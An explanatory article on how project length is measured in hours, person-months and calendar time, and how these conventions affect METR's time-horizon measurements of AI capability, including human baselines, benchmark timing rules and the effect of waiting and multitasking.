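# Person-hours, team size and calendar time: measuring how long human projects take

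## Three ways to state the length of a project

People state the length of a project in three main ways: as hours of work, as person-months added up over a team, or as the calendar time between the first day and the last. These can differ several-fold for the same project. Cost estimators and project managers have long relied on such figures, and evaluators of AI systems now use them to describe how hard a task a system can complete.

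Suppose five people work on a project for six calendar months. If their employer books each of them at 167 hours a month, the project takes 30 person-months, or 5,010 paid hours. Nobody works with full attention through every paid hour. If 60% of the hours go into focused work (an assumption for this example, not a survey result), that leaves about 3,000 focused hours. About 4,380 hours pass between the first morning and the last evening, and a member of the team might remember "six months", or "about 600 hours of real work" of their own. Each of these is a correct answer to "how long did it take?"

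### Hours, person-months and the calendar

*Focused work-hours* are the hours a person spends actively working on the project, excluding breaks, other projects and waiting. *Paid hours* are the hours an employer books to the project, including staff meetings, slow afternoons and time spent waiting for an experiment to end. Converting paid hours to focused hours requires either a record of what people did or an assumed share of paid hours that were focused. If the share is assumed, the result is proportional to it. The example project would contain about 2,000 focused hours at 40% and about 4,000 at 80%.

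A *person-month* is one person's paid working time for a month. The unit doesn't specify calendar time, so 30 person-months could be five people for six months or one person for two and a half years, although the two arrangements might not produce the same result. Software engineers have used person-months for decades to estimate costs. The best-known cost model, COCOMO, which Barry Boehm first published in 1981, estimates the labour in a software project mainly from the size of the program. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives separate equations for labour and calendar time. For an average project of 100,000 lines of code, they give about 587 person-months and about 30 calendar months, which implies an average staff of 20. The manual uses person-months rather than dollars because organisations differ so much in what they include in labour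 costs.

Two managers using the same unit could correctly report different lengths for one project, because they still have to choose whose time to count and which phases to include. COCOMO's totals include project managers but not secretaries or higher management. For iterative development, they cover the two core phases of a project, from agreed objectives to a first working release. Including the start-up phase before them and the hand-over phase after them adds 18% to the labour and 25% to the calendar time.

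*Calendar time* is the time that elapses between a project's start and its finish, with nights, weekends and waiting included. *Waiting time* is the part of calendar time in which an experiment, an approval, a reply or another project holds up the work. How far a team can shorten the calendar depends on which steps can run side by side. The example project might have seven steps:

| Step | Calendar weeks | Cannot start before the end of |
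|---|---|---|
| Agree on the design | 3 | (nothing) |
| Collect the data | 8 | the design |
| Write the software | 6 | the design |
| Run the main experiment | 5 | the data and the software |
| Write the documentation | 4 | the software |
| Analyse the results | 7 | the experiment |
| Obtain outside approval | 3 | the analysis and the documentation |

The steps add up to 36 weeks, but some of the team can collect data while others write software. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest possible calendar time. In the example it consists of the design, data collection, experiment, analysis and approval, which take 3 + 8 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 26 weeks, or six months. The software has two weeks to spare, so writing it faster would not make the project finish sooner. Halving the data collection to four weeks would save only two weeks,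 because the chain through the software would then be the longest, at 24 weeks.

The experiment and the approval take eight of the 26 weeks. Someone can finish the documentation during the first two weeks of the experiment, but the analysis cannot begin until the experiment ends, however many people are free. Those five weeks may need only a few days of anyone's attention. They add five weeks to calendar time, very few focused work-hours, and as many paid hours as the employer chooses to book.

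### How long a month is

The word "month" can also refer to quite different numbers of hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts a month as 167 working hours, which is roughly a 40-hour week for 50 weeks of the year, divided by twelve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to forecast when AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person a month. They chose working hours to keep the comparison fair, since people cannot work around the clock.

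A person-month in COCOMO is 152 hours of work, or 19 eight-hour days, which is shorter than the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month. COCOMO's figure excludes weekends, holidays, vacation and sick leave, and the USC Center for Software Engineering found it consistent with practical experience.

The gap between METR's 167 hours per person-month and COCOMO's 152 is about 10%. The 5,010 paid hours of the example make 30 person-months by METR's count and 33 by COCOMO's, a difference that most budgets could cover. But the choice of convention can also affect other figures. COCOMO lets users change the number of hours in a person-month, and entering 160 instead of 152 gives about 5% fewer person-months. Because the model calculates calendar time from person-months, the estimated schedule also gets shorter, even though the project hasn't changed.

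A clock month is more than four times as long as either working month, so a reader who takes "a one-month task" to mean 730 hours of work will overestimate the task by that factor. A subtler mistake is to treat 167 hours of METR task time as the 167 hours an employee is at work in a month. METR asks the people it times to finish as quickly as they can, so its task times are closer to focused hours than to paid ones. Assuming 60% of paid hours are focused, an employee would need about seven weeks on the job to put in 167 focused hours.

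### Why AI evaluators count in human time

A *dangerous-autonomy threshold* is a stated level of independent AI capability at which a developer or government is to add safeguards or stop. Kwa and colleagues' concerns include AI autonomously developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and replicating itself outside human control. They note that many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities. Such a commitment needs a unit of measurement, and scores on ordinary tests are a poor one. AI systems soon reach the top of any given test, and percentages on different tests have no clear relation to each other, so it is hard to compare systems of very different ability. Human time gives a common scale from seconds to months, and laypeople have some sense of how much work a day or a month represents.

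Kwa and colleagues built on this idea to define the *time horizon*, the human completion time of tasks at which an AI system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. They timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each system of the form p = σ(β(log h − log t)). The variable t is the time a person takes, p is the system's chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). These figures describe task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. According to METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents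 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. A later note on METR's site, by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a system can replace with a 50% success rate.

Even so, misreadings are common. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributed them to the complexity of the measures behind the plot. One mistake is to read the 50% as an even chance of success on every task of the stated length. In METR's example, an agent running GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,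 and had mixed results on the rest.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range the relation was close to linear. So moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. How hard it is to reach a threshold set at some multiple of today's horizon can therefore depend on how long today's horizon is.

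For a task that one person finishes in an afternoon, the choice of measure makes little difference, because there is no team, there is little to wait for, and four hours of work take about four hours by the clock. Most of the evidence on time horizons comes from tasks closer in length to this one than to the example project. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since presented newer METR evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times. The tasks behind the earlier horizons were also self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration, as the note on METR's site points out.

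Suppose a developer promises to stop when an AI system can carry out "a six-month project" unaided, and has the five-person project in mind. One team member's paid time over the six months is 1,002 hours. The whole team's is 5,010, of which about 3,000 are focused. If the two paid-time figures are treated as time horizons, which is doubtful for team work, they differ by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, AI systems would reach the higher threshold about 16 months after the lower one. At the 143-day rate they obtained from 2024 models alone, the gap would be about 11 months. The developer would therefore need to specify whether the threshold refers to the hours people worked, the labour their employer paid for, or the months that went by.

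## How evaluators time one person at work

The hours in METR's time horizons come from *human baselines*, which are timed attempts by people, used to measure how long a task takes. Each person works alone, so there are no colleagues' hours to add and no approvals to wait for. The result still depends on who makes the attempt, what they know beforehand, which attempts count, and how evaluators combine times from several attempts.

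### From attempts to a task length

Suppose an evaluator wants to time one person on a small piece of the five-person project, writing a script that cleans the collected data. Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. To turn this work into an HCAST-style task, the evaluator would write instructions, supply starting files and add a program that scores the result automatically.

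The evaluator then hires people to time. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors who were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains that timing random people would tell us little because they don't do such tasks in real life, so METR looks for people who plausibly would.

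In the opinion piece *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The contractors are not typical, and Kwa and colleagues think they are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter than an average engineer's. But one of the main authors writes in a note on METR's site that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster still. METR's times are therefore those of someone more skilled than an average engineer but less skilled than a top one.

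Contractors work on the same software platform as the AI systems and generally get the same instructions and tools. Nobody briefs them on the wider project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It pays them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the other contractors.

The recorded time includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, these two activities took between 25% and 75% of the time. Contractors also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. So part of the recorded time for a short task is fixed and has little to do with the task's difficulty. This may be one reason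 Fithian found that human time hardly correlates with difficulty for AI on tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

On tasks of 30 seconds or less, the fixed overhead would make up most of the measured time. METR has a separate set of these tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions). One example is picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR timed its own employees in a purpose-built web app, starting the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopping it when they chose an answer.

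Kwa and colleagues don't say whether the clock stops for a meal or while a program runs, and they refer readers to the HCAST paper for more detail. Machine time could matter a lot in machine learning. Someone who works for an hour, waits three hours for a training run and then spends half an hour on the results has taken four and a half hours if the clock keeps running, and one and a half if it stops during the run.

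Now suppose three contractors finish the script, in two, four and eight hours. The arithmetic mean is 14/3 hours, or 4 hours 40 minutes. METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4 hours

This geometric mean is 14% below the arithmetic mean, and the gap grows as the times spread out. For attempts of one, four and 16 hours, the geometric mean is still four hours, while the arithmetic mean is seven.

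Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, so people differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts. One very slow person can dominate an arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean better predicts how AI systems perform. Either mean is defensible, but the choice affects the time horizons. According to the note on METR's site, the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, and different conventions for human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

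Such changes directly affect the horizon. The curve that METR fits depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the task length, so if every task became 25% longer, every horizon would too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

The choice of mean has such a large effect because individual times are very noisy. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If the errors are independent, 80% of three-attempt averages would fall within a factor of about 1.8.

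### Attempts that fail

METR calculates task lengths only from the people who finished. Suppose a fourth contractor works on the script until the eight paid hours run out. METR would leave this attempt out and the length would stay at four hours, even though this person would evidently have needed more than eight. Counting the attempt as exactly eight hours would raise the geometric mean to about 4 hours 45 minutes, and the true figure would be higher. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the outcome they are tracking. They use survival analysis, which counts such a case as lasting at least as long as the time observed. Rein mentions this as an option for METR, but says it would need more attempts at each task.

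Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. The attempts they dropped included failures, attempts at tasks outside their selection, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They left out failures partly because they had too few attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. They also thought many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system. Some lacked the expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly and moving to another task.

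How much this matters depends on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors themselves, as they do for an AI system. It came out at about an hour and a half, although people paid for up to eight hours might be expected to have a horizon of about that length. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. If many of the failures instead happened because the tasks were hard, the recorded task lengths are too short, and so are the horizons that METR calculates from them.

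The bias is probably worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100. If attempts end at eight hours and only successes count, both tasks will appear to take about four and a half hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The exact figures need checking, because this is a pseudonymous blog post and its author says that AI wrote practically all of the code. The increase is consistent with METR's view that including failures would make the measured tasks longer.

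Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a different worry about timing only people who can do a task. Many people can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand in a couple of minutes. Far fewer can solve a simple differential equation, but those who can may take no longer. By METR's measure the two tasks would be about equally long, although the equation seems harder. A task's length in hours is therefore a poor guide to how rare the necessary skill is. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. AI systems can already answer questions that very few people can, yet they still fail at errands that most people manage. He hopes that human time captures something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he calls this an open area.

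### What the contractors don't know

Employees know a lot about their work that a task's instructions don't include. Someone who maintains a piece of software may remember a similar bug from last year, know which file to open first, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge *context*, and they designed most of their tasks to need little of it.

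To see how much context matters in real work, they took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One of the five contained two unrelated pieces of work, so they split it, making six. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve each issue and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Maintainers then scored the solutions as they would score a colleague's, from 0 for a solution that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could accept as it was. Four of the six have times for both groups:

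| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| 9, second part (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this by saying that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The low end comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution scored 0.25, meaning it needed changes before anyone could accept it. A finished solution would have taken longer, so the ratio for that issue is probably too low.

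The gap could also be a roughly fixed amount of time rather than a multiplier. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, and these differences are much more alike than the ratios are. This would happen if an outsider needed somewhat over an hour to find their way around the code and then worked at roughly a maintainer's speed. Four issues are too few to settle the question. The only issue that took the maintainers longer than 20 minutes (they needed almost four hours) has no contractor time, so there is no evidence here about the gap on long tasks.

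The two readings give very different times for the cleaning script. If four hours is a contractor's time and the ratio holds, a member of the five-person team would need between 13 and 48 minutes. If instead getting started takes a contractor about 80 minutes, the team member would need 2 hours 40 minutes. For a task of several weeks, a fixed 80 minutes would hardly matter, although a larger project might also take longer to learn.

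Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI systems on the issues, and the results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required simple comments in 10 files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no AI system completed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors seemed to struggle because they often didn't know the tools, while the AI systems seemed to have trouble with the larger context of the code rather than the tools.

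For this reason METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context. It says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. An employer who reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work will overestimate what the system can do.

### Most long tasks have no measured time

Long tasks are the most relevant to a dangerous-autonomy threshold, but METR has timed people on very few of them. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 before. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, which this count does not include.

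Timing people on long tasks is expensive. One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on it. An attempt can also take all eight paid hours without producing a usable time. When a task has no successful attempt, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate can draw on similar tasks that people did complete, or on quality-control runs under looser conditions.

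The contributor says nobody completed their task under METR's timed conditions, so the main evidence of its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor is confident that both were honest, but doesn't trust a system with this incentive. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

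METR's March 2026 analysis compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which for a 16-hour estimate means between four and 64 hours. The largest values in noisy data tend to be too high, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. One rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading AI systems by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Overestimating the longest tasks and leaving out failed attempts bias the results in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

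These errors matter less for the trend. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual task times hardly change the slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

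The HCAST contributor also repeated METR's forecast without the estimated tasks and got almost the same date for AI systems completing month-long tasks. One explanation the contributor offers is that AI systems hardly ever succeeded at the estimated tasks, so their estimated lengths made little difference. That result is less reassuring now, because by March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and nearly all task lengths in that range are estimates. The note on METR's site includes a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR consistently over- or underestimates long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

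### Hours from different benchmarks

Other sets of tasks come with human times, but these aren't directly comparable because the sets' creators started and stopped the clock at different points.

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) consists of seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a training script run as fast as possible. Contractors had a limit of eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave every task a length of eight hours, and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI systems. This length is the time people were allowed, and some may have reached the pass mark after five hours and spent the other three improving on it. The contractors could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

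The times in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software, are estimates. Annotators sorted the problems into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, by how long they expected a fix to take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

METR has also estimated the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for every 1% gain in speed, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors spent most of the hours they described on ideas that didn't work. HCAST times count only people who eventually succeeded, including the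 time they spent on dead ends.

| Tasks | What the hours cover | Whose hours | Does waiting for a machine count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Reading, preparation and work until success | One contractor per attempt | Kwa and colleagues give no rule |
| RE-Bench | A fixed allowance of eight hours | One contractor per attempt | Kwa and colleagues give no rule |
| SWAA | Reading one question and answering it | One METR employee per attempt | There is nothing to wait for |
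| SWE-bench Verified | A guess at the time for a fix, after a few hours with the code | An imagined engineer | Depends on what the annotator had in mind |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Estimated work per 1% gain, including failed ideas | Contributors to a public project | METR priced computing separately from labour |

The human times in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges that Zhang, Perry and colleagues published in 2024, come from competing teams. If a team of four solves a challenge in three hours, the work could be anything from three person-hours to 12, depending on how many of them were working on it. Dividing or multiplying the team's time by its size wouldn't give one person's time.

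Treating such hours as equivalent can produce large errors, as METR's check of SWE-bench Verified shows. METR converted the "under 15 minutes" label to 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of the ends of the range. Contractors then tried four of these tasks and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of their times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times that estimate, and the arithmetic mean is 46 minutes. On two tasks labeled one to four hours, the contractors took 132 minutes on average, close to METR's estimate of 120. Six tasks are a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if getting to know the code added a fixed amount of time to each task.

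No single conversion factor would therefore correct the labels, since multiplying them all by eight would fix those for short tasks but make those for long tasks wrong. Uncorrected labels also distort the results, mostly for weaker AI systems, whose horizons fall among the short tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. Because the weaker systems had much shorter horizons on SWE-bench Verified, progress looked faster there, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates may explain part of this difference.

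METR's main suite combines two kinds of hours, the time allowed for RE-Bench tasks and the time people took to complete HCAST tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite come from RE-Bench, and each counts as eight hours long by definition. These few tasks can have a large effect on the results. When METR removed all publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. METR found no sign that these scores were illegitimate.

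Almost every one of these rules would give a different time for the cleaning script. METR's method gives four hours, and the arithmetic mean gives 4 hours 40 minutes. An allowance like RE-Bench's would give eight hours, regardless of who did the work. A contest that recorded only the winner's time would give two hours. A colleague who already knew the data might need anywhere from 13 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. To combine such figures, an evaluator would need to time people on a sample of tasks from each source under one set of rules, separately for short and long tasks.

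## Waiting for experiments, approvals and feedback

METR's contractors worked alone on self-contained tasks, so they had little to wait for except their own programs. A project that lasts for months usually also depends on shared machines, reviewers and colleagues, and the people doing it often have other projects. Each of these can add weeks of calendar time without adding any focused work.

Even during office hours, people don't spend all their time on the project. The software engineer Watts Humphrey said in an InformIT interview that engineers in various organisations spend between three and 12 hours of a 40-hour week on project tasks. He was describing organisations that didn't use the working methods he had developed, so he had some reason to favour a low figure. If he is right, the example project contains at most about 1,500 focused hours, half of the 3,000 assumed so far.

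### Machines and physical processes

Hiring more or better people wouldn't shorten the five-week experiment in the example project. The team could shorten it by buying more machines, if the experiment can run on several at once, or by settling for a smaller experiment. Some processes can't be shortened in either way, such as testing whether a battery holds its charge for a month.

How much working time an employee loses to a run also depends on when it starts. If an employee starts a 16-hour run at 5 p.m., it ends at 9 a.m. and they lose no office hours. If a run ends at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the result goes unused for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. An AI system that works around the clock could use the Friday result immediately, but it would wait the full 16 hours for every 16-hour run, including the overnight runs that take up none of the employee's office hours.

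### Queues for reviewers and approvers

Work can spend far longer in a queue than in review. Suppose one reviewer can check an average of ten pieces of work a day, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(c − a) days, where c is the average number of pieces the reviewer can check per day and a is the average number that arrive. That time is half a day with eight arrivals a day, a full day with nine, and two days with nine and a half. A small increase in other people's output can therefore double the time to a decision, even though the reviewer still spends an average of only a tenth of a day on each piece.

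AI coding tools have put reviewers in this position. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their accepted *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) within 12 months. The data cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. From early 2025 to the end of that period, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

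He and colleagues divided the life of a pull request into three phases and compared AI-written requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was in place, the coding phase was about 3% shorter for AI-written requests. The wait for a first human response was about 15% longer, and the time from that response to a final decision about 20% longer. Overall, AI-written requests took 22% longer. This is only a correlation, since developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review for reasons other than size.

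The time within which 90% of accepted requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests that received written comments from a human reviewer, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because fewer requests went through this human review. The share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

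So the company cut the wait mainly by requiring less human review. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, although this measure would miss many defects. Unlike a battery test, an approval is something an organisation can choose to do without, at some risk.

### Replies from other people

A question may take two minutes to answer, but the person who knows the answer may be in a meeting, asleep or on leave. If colleagues in distant time zones manage one exchange a day, a question that needs four exchanges takes them four days, while colleagues in the same office might settle it in half an hour.

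James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus measured this kind of delay in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003). They used records of software changes and a survey of developers to compare work at one site with work split between sites. Split work took about two and a half times as long as similar work at a single site. It also tended to involve more people, which can slow work even when they share an office, so distance may not explain all of the delay.

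### Several projects at once

People rarely sit idle while they wait. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, asked 13 developers to keep a daily time diary for a year. The developers came from four departments of an organisation that built software for a switching system and had about 3,000 software developers. For each hour, they recorded whether they were working on an assigned project, waiting for something the project needed, or doing something else.

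Elapsed time was about 2.5 times working time, so the developers spent roughly 40% of that elapsed time on the project. Most of the rest went to other projects that had taken priority. Most developers had two projects at once, which Perry and colleagues believe is how organisations deal with work that gets stuck.

The ratio of 2.5 includes weekends as time not worked, according to a footnote in the longer account of the research in *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies* (Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, 1994). Someone who worked on the project every weekday but no weekends would have a ratio of 7/5, or 1.4. If the developers took weekends off, the 40% of all days they spent on the project equals 56% of weekdays, so other work and waiting took up a little under half of the working week.

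The diaries also overstate focused work. Perry and colleagues had an observer watch some of the developers to check their entries. In one comparison, which they call typical, the developer recorded a single block of design work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The observer made 13 entries for that day, and only about five hours were related to the design. The "working time" in the study is therefore closer to paid hours than to hours of focused work.

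Perry and colleagues also found that coding often involved the least blocking of any phase, probably because it depends little on outside experts and equipment. *Waiting in software projects*, which re-analyses an earlier 30-month diary of one developer's work, concludes that waiting was more common early in a project. Both results come from studies of very few people. If they hold more widely, a benchmark of mostly coding tasks covers the part of a project where waiting matters least.

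A second project fills the waiting time on the first, but it can also cause delays of its own. *Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, shows how. In any system where items arrive and leave at the same average rate,

number of open projects = projects finished per month × months each project stays open

Suppose someone finishes one project a month and spends 167 paid hours on each, no matter how many projects are open at once. With one open at a time, each project takes a month from start to finish. With three open, each takes three months on average, and with six open, each takes six.

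In the example project, 18 of the 26 weeks on the critical path depend on the team's own work (design, data collection and analysis). If all five people gave half their time to another project, those 18 weeks would become 36. The experiment and the approval would still take 8 weeks, so the project would take 44 weeks instead of 26, for the same 3,000 focused hours.

Little's law takes the rate of finishing as given. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2010), in *Juggling Tasks*, show that this rate can fall too. They model a worker who divides a fixed amount of effort equally among all open projects. If the worker opens new projects faster than anyone could finish them, the number finished per year (ω) satisfies

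ln(ν/ω) = (ν − ω)/c

where ν is the number opened per year and c is the number the worker could finish by concentrating on them in turn. Take a worker who could finish ten a year but opens 12. The equation gives ω ≈ 8.2, so opening two more projects a year means finishing almost two fewer. Each new project takes effort away from others that were nearly done, and more and more of the work ends up in projects that aren't finished.

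The backlog in this example grows by about 3.8 projects a year. After two years, 7.5 projects are open and a new one will take 11 months to complete. A project started after four years will take 22 months. Each still needs only about five weeks of work. The work per project might also grow because people forget where they left off, which Coviello and colleagues consider in an extension of the model.

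Real workers don't have to split their effort equally, and someone who always worked on the project closest to completion would avoid the slowdown. Coviello and colleagues suggest that workers often don't do this because each client or co-author presses for attention to their own project. There can also be good reasons to start early, such as when a court needs to issue a preliminary injunction long before it can decide the case.

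*Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010) takes its main evidence from judges at the labour court in Milan. These judges held first hearings in about 130 cases a quarter and closed slightly fewer, so the number of open cases rose from about 100 in 2000 to over 200 in 2005. An increase of 100 over five years means they closed about five fewer cases a quarter than they opened, or about 125. Dividing the open cases by this rate gives about ten weeks from first hearing to completion at the start, and about 21 weeks at the end. Completion times in the court's data also rose, although the judges were gaining experience and worked no less hard.

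A trend like this could have other causes, such as cases becoming more complicated. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) therefore compared judges with the same workload. Those who kept more trials open at once took longer to complete their caseloads. The court assigns cases by lottery, which makes it less likely that the slower judges simply had harder cases. Coviello and colleagues conclude that working on many trials at once substantially lowered productivity.

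Software companies also spread people across projects. The Shape of Code blog post *Projects are worked on in fits and starts* looks at project 614 in CESAW, a dataset of software-project records. From July 2014 onwards, 28 people worked on it for about three staff-years in total. At 167 hours a month, that is about 6,000 paid hours, only 20% more than the five-person example project. On average, each person contributed about 215 hours, or between five and six weeks. (The post gives seven weeks, which doesn't match its total.) Weekly hours varied widely, with a large drop around Christmas and a smaller one at Thanksgiving.

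The post's explanation is that software companies move staff between projects so that they always have paid work when one project stalls. The data can't confirm this, because it's impossible to follow a person from one project to another in the records. Bill Nichols, who knows the dataset, commented that the "project" was more or less continuous work and that its separate planning stages were closer to what people usually mean by a project. Some of the gaps may therefore be pauses between small projects, but a calendar length measured from the first entry to the last would include every gap.

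### What a faster worker saves

If waiting stays the same when the worker gets faster, then

calendar time = work / speed-up + waiting

If a project needs 160 hours of work and 320 hours of waiting, both counted in office hours, it lasts 480 hours, or 12 weeks. A worker who is ten times faster finishes the work in 16 hours but still waits 320, so the project lasts 336 hours, or 8.4 weeks. The tenfold speed-up saves 30% of the calendar time.

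| Speed-up of the worker | Work (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Calendar time (hours) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 320 | 480 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 320 | 400 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 320 | 336 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 320 | 321.6 | 1.49 |

No worker, however fast, could finish in less than 320 hours, so the overall speedup is always below 1.5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program finishes when only part of it is sped up.

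The formula's weak point is its assumption that waiting time stays the same. If half of the 320 hours are spent waiting for colleagues to do their part, and the colleagues also become ten times faster, the total falls to 16 + 16 + 160 = 192 hours, a 2.5-fold speedup. Waiting can also grow, as it did for reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the additional output lengthened every wait by 20%, the project would take 16 + 384 = 400 hours, the same as with a worker who was only twice as fast and faced the original waits.

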